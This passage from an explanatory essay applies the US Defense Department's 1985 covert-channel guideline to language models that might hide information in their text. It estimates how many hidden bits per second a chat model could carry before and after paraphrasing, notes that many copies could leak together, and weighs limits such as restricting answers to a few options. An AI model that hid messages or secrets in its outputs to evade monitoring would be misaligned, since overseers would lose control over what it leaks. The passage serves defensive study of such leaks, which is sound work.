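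### A limit in bits per second

If no tool can remove every hidden bit, a reviewer could decide how many to tolerate. The US Defense Department took this approach in its 1985 criteria for secure computer systems, which include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. A covert channel is a way for a program to pass information in violation of the system's security policy. For example, a program with access to secret files might vary how quickly the computer responds, and a program without access could get information from the delays.

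The guideline classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Where possible, operators should be able to audit any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds. The guideline allows some leakage because removing slow channels can make a computer worse for its legitimate users, much as aggressive paraphrasing makes a text worse for its readers.

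A chat model that writes 50 tokens per second, with an entropy of 0.36 to 1.12 bits per token, could hide up to 18 to 56 bits per second. That is well above the acceptable rate in the 1985 standard but below the high one. Fifty tokens are about 225 characters, so a paraphrase that leaves 3 bits per kilobyte would reduce the hidden rate to 0.7 bits per second. That would be acceptable under the standard, though fast enough to call for an audit.

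The harm depends on the size of the secret as well as the rate of the leak. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes to leak, and about 1,800 words of text would take a day. Copying a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would take 500,000 years. A per-second limit therefore protects well against the theft of a large file but hardly at all against the theft of a password. Companies also run many copies of a model at once, and a thousand copies at 0.7 bits per second each could leak 700 bits per second in total. A limit for models would need to cover the total leaked during a task by all copies that could work together.

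It would also need a rule about which information must not pass to whom. The 1985 criteria could rely on security labels, because any flow from a secret file to a program without clearance was a violation, whatever it contained. A model's answer is supposed to inform its reader, and nobody has labelled which facts or choices of emphasis it must not convey. Developers could set clearer rules for particular cases, such as a model that handles passwords and writes reports for people who should not see those passwords.

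Someone would then have to find the largest possible leak. The Defense Department required developers of systems in its higher security classes to search for covert channels and measure or estimate each one's maximum rate. According to a 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's series on computer security, analysing one operating system, Secure Xenix, by one method took two programmer-years. For one of three variables in that system, searching the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations that automated analysis of the source code found.

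The guide also distinguishes potential channels from real ones. An analysis of the code may suggest a route that no program could ever use, so analysts count a route as real only after finding a realistic way to use it. Analysts can't list all the routes through a language model because it has no readable source code, so researchers have to test the methods they can think of, as Roger and Greenblatt did. Those tests show how much some methods can carry, but they don't establish a maximum, and developers would have to repeat them for every new model.

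Limiting a model to a few possible answers sets a firm maximum on the information its choice can carry. A choice among four options can carry at most 2 bits, however capable the model is. A similar limit is possible for machine-checked proofs, because someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can take the checker's verdict, which is at most one bit, and ignore the names and comments in the proof. The timing of an answer can also carry information, so the system would have to release answers on a fixed schedule too. These restrictions suit a model that sorts applications into categories, but they would rule out most uses of language models, including summaries, code and conversation.
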